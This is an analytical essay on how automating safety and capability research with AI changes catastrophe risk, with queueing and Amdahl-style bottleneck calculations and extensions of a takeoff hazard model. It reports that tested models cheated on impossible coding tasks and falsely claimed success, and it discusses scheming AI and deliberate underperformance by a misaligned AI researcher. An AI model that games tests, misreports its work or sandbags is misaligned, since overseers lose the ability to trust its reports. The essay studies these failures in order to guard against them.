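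Waiting times can then rise sharply. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submitting a job to getting the result is the job's running time divided by the fraction of capacity that is free. If the chips are busy 80 percent of the time, a one-day experiment takes five days on average, and at 95 percent it takes 20. A lab that adds AI researchers without adding chips could therefore slow its own experiments, especially if capability research needs the same chips.

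### How the slow parts limit the speed-up

The overall effect on a chain depends on how researchers divide their time. If activity i takes up a fraction fᵢ of the time and AI makes it sᵢ times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ).

This is a general form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of Soares's 25-year chains is 60 percent thinking (including reading and writing code), 30 percent experiments and 10 percent human review. Suppose also that AI makes thinking 15 times as fast, as in Finnveden's calculation, and experiments three times as fast, but doesn't change review. The 15 years of thinking shrink to one and the 7.5 years of experiments to 2.5, while review still takes 2.5. The chain then takes 6 years, a speed-up of about 4.2. If thinking took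 no time, the chain would still take 5 years.

| Illustrative case | Thinking | Experiments | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 15 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Thinking 15 times and experiments 3 times as fast | 1 year | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| The same, with instant thinking | 0 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Thinking 15 times as fast, review twice as fast, experiments 3 times as fast | 1 year | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 4.75 years |
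| Thinking 15 times as fast, but experiments take twice as long because of queues | 1 year | 15 years | 2.5 years | 18.5 years |

Once thinking is 15 times as fast, a lab gains little from speeding it up further. In this example, moving from Astra's standard speed to Ultrafast would save about 11 months, while doubling the speed of human review would save 15 months if reviews stayed as reliable. If the lab let a backlog of experiments build up, it would lose most of the time saved by faster thinking.

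The formula assumes that only one activity happens at a time. If the AI researchers could do all their thinking while experiments were running, the 6 years would shrink to 5. It also assumes that the chain needs the same amount of each activity as before, which is probably wrong. When thinking takes less time and fewer resources, researchers have good reason to do more of it to avoid slower activities.

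### Ways around the slow steps

One way is to choose experiments more carefully. Suppose the researchers in the example could skip half of their experiments by thinking three times as much. If thinking were only 15 times as fast, this would lengthen the chain from 6 years to 6.75. At the 113-fold speed-up of Astra Ultrafast, it would shorten the chain from about 5.1 years to 4.1. Faster thinking can therefore bring the total below the 5 years the table gives for instant thinking, as long as it also reduces the need for experiments.

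Researchers can also run smaller experiments. David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) describes Anthropic as keen on running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a big one. The ten can run at the same time, and each is much quicker. The minimum training time for a model with a billion parameters is seconds or minutes, depending on batch size. But researchers still need to know whether the results hold for large models, and some behavior may not appear in small ones at all. A lab could run most steps in a chain of experiments on small models and keep the expensive runs for a few checks, but later steps would have to wait for those checks.

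With enough chips, a lab can also run the next experiment before it knows the result of the current one, as in speculative decoding. If an experiment has three likely outcomes and each would call for a different follow-up, the lab can run all three follow-ups at the same time as the original and discard two of them. It finishes two rounds in the time of one, but runs four experiments instead of two. Covering three rounds takes 13 experiments instead of three, and covering five takes 121 instead of five. Parallel compute can save serial time this way, but the number of experiments soon becomes impractical.

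The method also works only if someone can list the likely outcomes beforehand, because a lab can't prepare a follow-up to a problem that nobody has thought of. In Africa's account of work at Google DeepMind on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, progress was slow even though the teams were very strong and had AI tools. They ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as an AI jury whose members made judgments that were too similar.

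Simulation would help in a different way. The simulator in Trammell's factory example lets engineers test changes without stopping the production line. Experiments on AI systems already run on computers, so the equivalent would be a quick way to predict how a training run will turn out. Labs can predict some outcomes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, for instance, rely on a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. Until researchers have an equally dependable formula for whether a model will deceive its users, they will have to train the model and test it.

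Theoretical research could avoid experiments altogether. In a 25-year chain with 90 percent thinking and 10 percent review, making the thinking 15 times as fast would cut the total to 4 years. If Soares is right that the longest chains are conceptual, compute could speed up the research that adding people can't.

It would work only if AI systems are good at the kind of thinking that theory requires. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate well-specified theoretical work perhaps 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. AI systems have since proved conjectures, which suggests that he was too cautious about precisely stated problems. But his main concern was formalization, which means turning a vague worry about AI into a question precise enough to answer, such as defining deception well enough to be sure that a test for it measures the right thing. He thought AI could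 suggest 20 possible definitions but could not judge which one captured the problem, and he expected it to make formalization only about twice as fast over the following 18 months.

If half the thinking in the theoretical chain were formalization and sped up only twofold, the chain would take almost 9 years instead of 4. Africa's estimate is a guess, and he says the quantitative evidence is thin. He also thinks the speedup could suddenly increase, for example if someone found a quick way to derive testable predictions from a proposed definition. Researchers could then discard bad definitions by testing them and rely less on the judgment of a few experienced people.

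## Checking fast safety research for errors

In the last section's 25-year chain, human review takes 2.5 of the 6 years that remain once AI has sped up thinking and experiments, so a lab in a hurry would want to shorten it. But research output doesn't count as safety knowledge if nobody can judge it. A method for detecting deception, for example, lowers the hazard rate only if it works, and a lab can't sensibly rely on it unless somebody can tell that it does.

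*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents produced results faster than people could check them. The two researchers told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of optimization theory and physical science, and gave them no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced 45 potential papers and eight proposed programs of experiments. At three working days each, which is short for a careful check, checking all 53 would take one person more than seven months. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is right. Someone who spends months producing a result usually understands it by the end, but a researcher who uses agents can now have dozens of results without having read them.

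### Three kinds of research

Some research is hard to check even without a backlog. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

Researchers judge "number go up" work mainly by whether some measurement improved. Much capability research is like this, and so is some safety research, such as training a model to lie less often on a standard test. Checking is easy because a program can calculate the score. But the score can improve while the behavior it is supposed to measure does not. To guard against this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also scored their AI agents' training methods on tests the agents had never seen.

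Carlsmith's "normal science" covers fields such as physics and biology. Researchers in these fields ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the other data, and what that interpretation predicts. Answering takes judgment, but new experiments can show that the judgment was wrong. He also includes mathematics, because people can reliably check proofs. A lot of alignment research also belongs in this category, such as the discovery that training a model on insecure code can make it misaligned more generally. Carlsmith thinks such work is in some ways easier to test than biology, since researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

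People are not especially good at checking normal science either. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira review, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors experimenters had planted in manuscripts. Large replication projects reproduced 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. These fields rely on later work to expose the mistakes that reviewers miss.

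Conceptual research is work that people have to check almost entirely by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the future. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how an AI might come to deceive its developers, defining what an agent is, and writing a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because mathematics and observation could test it. Without such tests, disagreements tend to last, and he considers humanity's record of judging conceptual research fairly weak.

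Soares thinks the most serial part of alignment is finding the right concepts, which may also be the hardest part to check. If so, compute would speed up the thinking in his long chains without giving anyone a faster way to check it. A new concept that led to proofs or testable predictions would be much easier to judge, as relativity was.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. At the end of each round, the lab estimates the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the new agents,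 which then help to assess their successors.

The estimate depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success. Some are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, for example, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows one. A task is hard to supervise when human judgment about the answer is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

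One such task is deciding what can be inferred from a test about an AI's behavior in the world. A lab can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so the lab has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how far the results apply to the real case.

Combining many results into a single estimate is also hard to supervise. Suppose a lab starts with even odds that its next AI is scheming, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, in the worst case they provide only as much evidence as one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is 33 percent.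 Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example to show that an assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper in it is correct.

Human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, largely because of how developers train the agents. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people. Where people judge badly, it removes only the errors they notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a file a name that lets the model under examination work out that it is being tested for scheming, and reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes.

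Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. They also produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Eventually, the case for a system's safety might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. If agents begin to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure could affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

In most fields, researchers could tolerate this because later work would reveal the errors. In alignment, a lab might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake in its safety assessment, and might not get another chance.

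There is little direct evidence for this argument. Bowkis and colleagues point to tests of models from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The tests show that AI agents can misreport their work when a task is too hard for them, but not that careful reviewers would believe the reports.

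Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks experimental work that people already know how to judge may be enough to produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Those systems could then help with the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues find difficult judgments even in tasks that look easy to check. For example, an agent that tries to provoke bad behavior from a model has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret the model's responses. Carlsmith agrees that writing a safety case is partly conceptual. They disagree about how many hard judgments people must get right before AI systems are good enough to help them judge.

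A misaligned AI researcher could also deliberately do worse work than it can, so checks that catch honest mistakes might not be enough.

### Believed and real safety knowledge

In the stock model, real safety knowledge determines the hazard rate, but a lab has to make decisions using the amount of knowledge it believes it has. Suppose that a fraction q of the results it accepts are wrong. If all the results would have been equally valuable when right, and the wrong ones provide no protection, then

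real S = (1 − q) × believed S,

and the true hazard rate is e^(q × believed S) times what the lab thinks it is.

Suppose a lab believes its stock of safety knowledge is S = 2, but half of its results are wrong. Its real stock is S = 1, so the hazard is e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7, times what it expects. If the cumulative hazard of the takeoff period would be 1.386 without any safety knowledge, the lab expects a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, but the actual chance is 40 percent.

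Even so, the research has helped, because the chance of catastrophe would have been 75 percent without it. The harm comes from how the lab acts on its mistaken belief. Suppose the lab will go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent. It would hold back if it had no safety research, or if it knew that its real stock was 1. Because it thinks the stock is 2, it goes ahead and takes a 40 percent risk.

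The same error rate also distorts the estimate more as the stock grows. The table gives the true hazard as a multiple of the believed hazard.

| Share of accepted results that are wrong | Believed S = 1 | Believed S = 2 | Believed S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 25 percent | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50 percent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

A lab may need a large stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, just having the most capable model in use carries a hazard rate of 2.82 a month if the lab has no safety knowledge. The lab needs a stock of about 4.05 to bring that rate down to a regulator's limit of 0.0492. If a quarter of the results behind that stock were wrong, the real rate would be about 0.135 a month, almost three times the limit, and a regulator who relied on the same results would think the lab was within the limit.

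Errors that occur together are worse than errors spread evenly. Suppose everything the lab knows depends on a single assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being right. The lab's real stock of knowledge is then either 2, with a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, or 0, with a 75 percent chance. The average chance of catastrophe is 46 percent, compared with 40 percent when exactly half the results are wrong.

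Nobody knows what q would be for automated alignment research. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a rough illustration in *FARS*. They built a system that writes papers about AI without human help, then gave volunteer experts the papers to review, along with the code, logs and raw results. The reviewers reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they couldn't verify, in 39 of 140 papers, or 28 percent.

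A sensible lab would not accept all those papers, however. Only about 50 of the 282 reviews gave a score high enough for acceptance, and one of those 50 reported an integrity problem. Rejecting weak papers therefore removes most of the known problems. But the one-in-50 figure excludes problems the reviewers missed, and it is low partly because reviewers who notice a problem are likely to give the paper a bad score.

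A lab that knew its error rate could allow for it. If AI researchers produced results ten times as fast as people and half were wrong, they would still produce correct results five times as fast as people who made no mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring the error rate of AI reviewers by having experts check a random sample of the claims they accept.

Such an audit can count only the errors that the experts recognize. If they notice one error in three, an observed error rate of 5 percent means a true rate of 15 percent. The lab could estimate how many errors its experts miss by planting some in the sample, but it can plant only the kinds it knows about. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about errors of kinds that the lab doesn't know about.

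### Proofs and AI reviewers

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer can take a long time to find the factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to see whether they are right. Carlsmith adds that a lab at first only has to recognize work as good as that of top human experts, rather than judge superhuman research, and experts already judge one another's work.

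Researchers judge a colleague's paper by more than its contents, because they usually also know that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one. A lab knows much less about how an AI system came to write a convincing paper. Alignment experts also disagree about which existing research is good.

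Checking helps most when a computer can do all of it. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, later certified it. AI systems now write research-level proofs for a proof assistant called Lean, which checks the AI's reasoning so that nobody has to trust it.

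Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one the researchers meant to prove. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another project, on the physics of gases, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because it applied to nothing except zero. A human reviewer noticed the problem. In alignment, the equivalent might be a proof that a system is honest under a definition that leaves out the most dangerous forms of deception.

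People would still have to check the definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking only them would save time. But choosing a good definition of something like deception is the kind of work that Africa expects AI to speed up least.

AI reviewers can also help with research that no proof assistant can check, and they can work as fast as AI researchers do. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents found every known error before a person looked at the work. In one case, agents reported verified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found in an audit that their checking program had been accepting invalid steps. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim, and verified 203 results in a new run.

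AI reviewers help less if they all make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges were wrong about the same items. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A lab would gain more from models made by different companies, or from rerunning experiments, than from extra copies of the same reviewer.

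Automated research may also increasingly take whatever form automated reviewers reward, a feedback loop described in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Changes in wording alone can already alter a paper's score. Keeping people in charge of the checking may help. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Teams of people scored 94 percent without AI and 91 percent with AI assistance, while teams led by AI scored about 37 percent. Newer models may do better, but if a person has to lead every check, human time still limits how fast a lab can add to its knowledge.

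### Training AI for work that people judge badly

More reviewing helps little when the reviewers' judgment is the problem. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that labs have to train AI agents to do hard-to-supervise work reliably from the start. Human approval is a poor training signal for this because it also rewards errors that people find convincing. Their paper considers two alternatives, but neither is ready.

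One approach is to train agents on related tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over, which researchers call generalization. For instance, an agent could practice predicting the results of existing honesty tests before designing a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. The lab also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless it can judge the harder task, which it couldn't do in the first place.

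The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. Many versions divide a difficult question into easier ones. For example, when two AI systems debate, a human judge might need to settle only the point on which the argument depends. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason, as in the example of the ten papers.

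Researchers can test both approaches on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Carlsmith suggests testing whether physicists who don't work on string theory can reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that has never seen them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI helps them spot the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with tasks that only experts can judge.

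Experiments like these are normal science, so automated researchers could run many of them. This is Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that progress on work that is easy to check will help with work that isn't. The weak point is that somebody must still decide whether a method that works for string theory or planted mistakes will also work for alignment.

Like safety researchers, companies that want AI to develop medicines or plan business strategy need to distinguish good work from work that merely looks good, as do labs that automate capability research. Carlsmith expects these commercial incentives to attract a lot of effort to the problem, and some of the resulting methods should be useful for alignment.

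He sees limits to this too. If an AI's mistake in capability research ruins a training run, the company can usually try again, but a mistake in a safety case could be irreversible. Capability research can also rely more on simple measurements, so labs may be able to automate it without first learning to check conceptual work. If they put off fields like biology, good methods for judging less measurable research might not arrive until AI systems are much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

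## How faster research changes the risk of catastrophe in a hazard model

Automated researchers can speed up capability research as well as safety research, so their overall effect on risk depends on when the danger arises and how much safety knowledge the lab has by then. Gan's model of the takeoff period includes both factors.

### The hazard equation

Gan measures capability with an index, F, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. At any moment in between, the hazard rate is

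hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt, the pace of capability growth, gives a monthly rate that can be added to h(F). Both risks are those a lab would face if it had learned nothing about safety since the takeoff period began.

In Gan's model, an unregulated lab follows the full-speed path. At the end of that path, state risk and step risk would each add 2.82 a month to the hazard rate without the protection of the lab's knowledge, for a total of 5.64. The lab's knowledge stock is 1.55 by then, which multiplies the total by e^(−1.55), or 0.21. The hazard rate is therefore 1.20 a month, up from 0.0047 at the start.

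Capability advances slowly at first and then very fast. Besides the tenfold AI speed-up of capability research, Gan assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Together with the speed-up, this growth in compute makes research 28 times as fast after 18 months. The lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months for the second half, where three quarters of the cumulative hazard arises.

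Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month as long as the lab gives safety research its usual 5 percent of compute. Each month of this growth reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. The group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan says his results show what the group's judgments imply and are not estimates.

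The group also judged that strict regulation based on safety cases could reduce the risk to around 40 percent, and Gan uses this judgment to estimate the productivity of safety research. He treats such regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, the lab does its usual amount of safety research and its compute stops growing. Afterward, the lab follows the full-speed path.

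A year of learning at 0.086 a month multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the lab's first model is already slightly dangerous. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose 0.086 to make this calculation come out at 40 percent, so that rate is not independent evidence about safety research.

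The results depend heavily on this number. When Gan halves it and leaves the models as dangerous as before, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. He also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range and that the danger ends when the takeoff period ends.

### Adding the two speed-ups

The following calculation extends Gan's model and is not his own. Let f₀(F) be the pace of capability growth at capability level F on his full-speed path, and let S₀(F) be the lab's stock of safety knowledge when it reaches that level. Suppose that capability grows *a* times as fast at every level, and that the lab gains safety knowledge *c* times as fast per month. Both *a* and *c* are relative to Gan's path, which already includes a tenfold speed-up of capability research from AI.

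1. The lab crosses a small range of capability, dF, in dF/(a · f₀) months.
2. State risk builds up by the month, so it contributes h · dF/(a · f₀) over that range. Step risk contributes k · dF at any speed.
3. The lab learns c times as much per month but has only 1/a as many months, so it gains c/a times as much knowledge while crossing the range.
4. The same is true of every earlier range, so the lab reaches capability F with a knowledge stock of (c/a) · S₀(F).

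Adding up the hazard over the whole capability range gives

H = ∫ [h/(a · f₀) + k] · e^(−(c/a) · S₀(F)) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also add up hazard over levels of technology instead of over time. In the formula above, the speed-ups affect both the time spent at each level and the knowledge in the exponent.

If a = c, the lab has the same knowledge at each capability level as before. State risk is divided by a because the lab spends less time at each level, and step risk stays the same. If a and c differ, the lab's protection also changes, which usually affects risk more than the time saved does because knowledge is in the exponent.

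A rough version is easy to work out by hand. S₀ rises from 0 to 1.55, but it is already about 1.3 when the lab enters the dangerous second half of the range. Using 1.4 throughout, with 0.693 of the original cumulative hazard from state risk and 0.693 from step risk, gives

H ≈ 0.693 · (1/a + 1) · e^(−1.4 · (c/a − 1)).

If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the exponent is zero and H falls to 1.04, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 65 percent. If only capability research goes twice as fast, the lab has half as much safety knowledge at each capability level, 0.7 instead of 1.4. This roughly doubles the hazard, which outweighs the time saved, so H rises to 2.09 and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 88 percent. If capability research goes twice as fast and safety research four times as fast, safety knowledge doubles to 2.8, H falls to 0.26, and the chance of catastrophe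 falls to about 23 percent.

| Capability speed-up (a) | Safety speed-up (c) | c/a | Chance of catastrophe with S₀ = 1.4 | Chance of catastrophe with S₀ rising from 0 to 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 87% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 29% | 32% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 17% | 19% |

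The last column uses Gan's own functions for h and k and the full path of S₀. Its values differ from the approximation by at most three percentage points.

Equal speed-ups cannot bring the risk below 50 percent here, because even instant progress would leave all of the step risk. Doubling c/a lowers the risk much more, with or without a faster takeoff.

Safety research can speed up a little less than capability research without raising the risk, because a faster takeoff reduces state risk. To keep the risk at 75 percent, safety research has to go about 1.6 times as fast if capability advances twice as fast, and nearly six times as fast if capability advances ten times as fast. For still larger capability speed-ups, the required safety speed-up approaches half the capability speed-up.

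Only correct results count toward c. If a lab produces results four times as fast but half of them are wrong, while its earlier research had no errors, c is 2 instead of 4. If capability advances twice as fast and the lab assumes c is 4, it would expect a 23 percent chance of catastrophe but face a 65 percent chance.

The same formula applies to a lower starting risk, with a smaller H. If the starting risk is 25 percent, doubling the speed of both capability and safety research lowers it to 19 percent. Doubling only the speed of capability research raises it to 35 percent, and doubling capability speed while quadrupling safety speed lowers it to 5 percent.

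### When the ratio matters less

The results also depend on Gan's equal split between state risk and step risk. If all the hazard were state risk, doubling only the speed of capability research would leave the chance of catastrophe at about 75 percent, because the time saved would almost exactly offset the lost knowledge. If it were all step risk, the chance would rise to 94 percent. Doubling the speed of both capability and safety research would lower the chance to 50 percent if all the hazard were state risk, and leave it at 75 percent if it were all step risk.

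Faster capability research can reduce the risk even if safety research doesn't speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an example in which every model is equally dangerous and there is no step risk, so delay only adds exposure. With Gan's rate of learning, doubling the speed of capability research would then cut the cumulative hazard by about a third. The example omits the conditions that make speed dangerous in his main scenario, where the worst hazards come last and the lab needs time to prepare for them.

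Faster capability research is also less harmful if safety research achieves little, because the lab then has less protection to lose. In the rough formula, doubling only the speed of capability research lowers the risk if the original stock is below about 0.58, rather than 1.4. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* has a similar reversal. At the division of compute it examines, slowing capability research slightly lowers the hazard if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, but raises it if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive.

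In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and could easily be high, partly because technology also brings solutions to existing dangers. Their argument is about technology in general. It would favor a faster AI takeoff only if the solutions arrived fast enough, which again depends on c/a.

Equal speed-ups could also be worse than the table shows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that running dangerous experiments faster leaves the total risk unchanged only if the danger of each one doesn't depend on how many others are under way. A lab that trains a new model every week may have too little time to examine each one. If doubling the pace doubled the step risk of each capability gain, doubling both speeds would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent.

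The c/a rule still holds in the versions of Gan's model where knowledge loses value as capability rises. This loss depends on capability rather than time, so the stock of knowledge at each capability level is still c/a times the original.

This rule doesn't apply to knowledge from before the takeoff period. Gan starts S at zero, so h and k already include the effect of everything the lab knew beforehand. A fast takeoff can't reduce that effect, so safety research done before AI speeds up research is a hedge against a low c/a.

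If the danger continues after the takeoff period, c matters on its own. Capability no longer changes, so a drops out, and the lab's remaining exposure depends on how quickly new knowledge reduces the final model's hazard. In Gan's version of this case, the hazard after the takeoff period is inversely proportional to c for a given stock of knowledge at the end of that period.

### Speed-ups that grow during the takeoff period

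AI researchers will probably improve during the takeoff period, so constant values of a and c are a simplification. In one version of his model, Gan lets the productivity of safety research rise with capability until it has tripled. This raises the final stock of knowledge by only 37 percent, from 1.55 to 2.13, because the lab spends about 15 of the 18 months in the first half of the capability range, when its AI researchers are still weak.

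Gan's main scenario has a large speed-up of the same kind, but only for capability research. The table gives the results of his equations without this speed-up, and with a matching one for safety research too. These results are again not Gan's own, and they assume that models at each level of capability are as dangerous as in his scenario.

| Research that AI makes ten times as fast by the end | Length of takeoff period | Final stock of safety knowledge | Chance of catastrophe |
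|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 months | 2.6 | 75% |
| Capability only (Gan's scenario) | 18 months | 1.55 | 75% |
| Capability and safety | 18 months | 3.3 | 41% |

The near tie between the top two rows is a coincidence. Without AI's help, the lab would have 12 more months to learn, but it would move through the most dangerous capability levels at about a fifth of the speed. The extra state risk roughly cancels out the benefit of the extra knowledge. A constant doubling of capability speed does more harm because it saves less time at the top of the range, where state risk is highest.

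The difference between the last two rows is the value of automated alignment research in this scenario. If AI helps safety research as much as it already helps capability research, the risk falls by 34 percentage points. But a tenfold speed-up at the end little more than doubles the final stock, for the same reason that tripling productivity adds only 37 percent.

Growing compute makes it harder to sustain a capability speed-up. Suppose AI researchers doubled the productivity of capability research at every level of capability. The lab would reach each level earlier, with less compute installed, so its pace would be twice the original at the start but only 1.35 times the original by the end. The formula for arrival dates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a takeoff period of 11.2 months, compared with 9 months if the pace stayed doubled. To keep the speed-up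 *a* at 2 throughout, AI researchers would have to make capability research 3.4 times as productive by the end.

### The learning multiplier

A lab can also learn faster by giving safety research more compute. In Gan's model, its rate of learning is then multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/s₀),

where s is safety's share of compute and s₀ is the usual 5 percent. This formula gives the 2.74-fold maximum mentioned earlier for a lab that puts all its compute into safety. Doubling the share to 10 percent makes learning 1.21 times as fast, and a share of 20 percent makes it 1.5 times as fast. A lab that spends no compute on safety still learns at half the usual rate.

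The multiplier depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. A lab that keeps the share at 5 percent has eight times as much safety compute after 18 months but learns no faster. This assumption could be realistic if experiments have to grow with the models, so that the larger compute budget is only enough for the same number of experiments. It seems less realistic for research on small models, or for AI researchers that need about as much compute to think through an argument as they did a year earlier.

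If the multiplier depends on the amount of compute, it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 · √8, or 1.91, by the end of the takeoff period at a constant share. Gan tests a version like this, but adjusts the hazards so that the original risk stays at 75 percent. If each model is instead as dangerous as in his main scenario, the final stock of knowledge is 2.14 rather than 1.55, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 59 percent even though the lab divides its compute the same way.

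Counting the amount of safety compute rather than its share also removes the upper limit of 2.74 times the original learning speed, which exists only because a share can't exceed 100 percent. A lab that devoted all its compute to safety would then be learning 6.8 times as fast by month 18. Learning ten times as fast would require 361 times the original safety compute. If safety's share stayed constant and total compute doubled every six months, a lab would reach that amount in a little over four years.

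Calendar time isn't a strict bottleneck in either version. Gan's formula adds learning from dedicated compute to learning that needs none, so a shortage of one doesn't hold back the other. But in a chain of research steps, each step has to wait for its slowest part. If a fifth of the original research time can't be shortened, c can't exceed 5, by the form of Amdahl's law used above for thinking, experiments and review.

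The table compares the two forms. It assumes that in the bottleneck form, the speed of everything except the fixed fifth grows with the square root of compute.

| Safety compute, as a multiple of the original | Gan's formula, if the amount counts | Bottleneck form, with a fifth of the time fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 |

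The two forms give almost the same result at 20 times the compute. Measuring moderate speed-ups would therefore provide little evidence about whether the upper limit exists, even though that limit determines the result at 10,000 times the compute.

### When a stock behaves like a flow

If c could grow without limit, the time needed to build safety knowledge would approach zero, and a lab could get all the protection it needed at the last moment.

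Take the knowledge stock of about 4.05 that the lab in Gan's scenario needs to meet the regulator's limit. Building it takes

4.05 / (0.086 · c) months.

| Safety speed-up (c) | Time needed to reach S = 4.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47 months |
| 2.74 | 17.2 months |
| 5 | 9.4 months |
| 10 | 4.7 months |
| 100 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1.4 days |

At c = 1,000, a lab that has never done any safety research is less than two days behind one that has done enough. A lab's risk therefore depends almost entirely on what it can pay for now rather than on what it spent in the past, so a flow model, such as Jones's model of spending on AI risk, would be a good approximation.

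The resemblance is incomplete because knowledge remains after the spending stops. If knowledge lost value as models became stronger, a lab with a very high c could quickly replace what it had lost, but it would have to keep spending.

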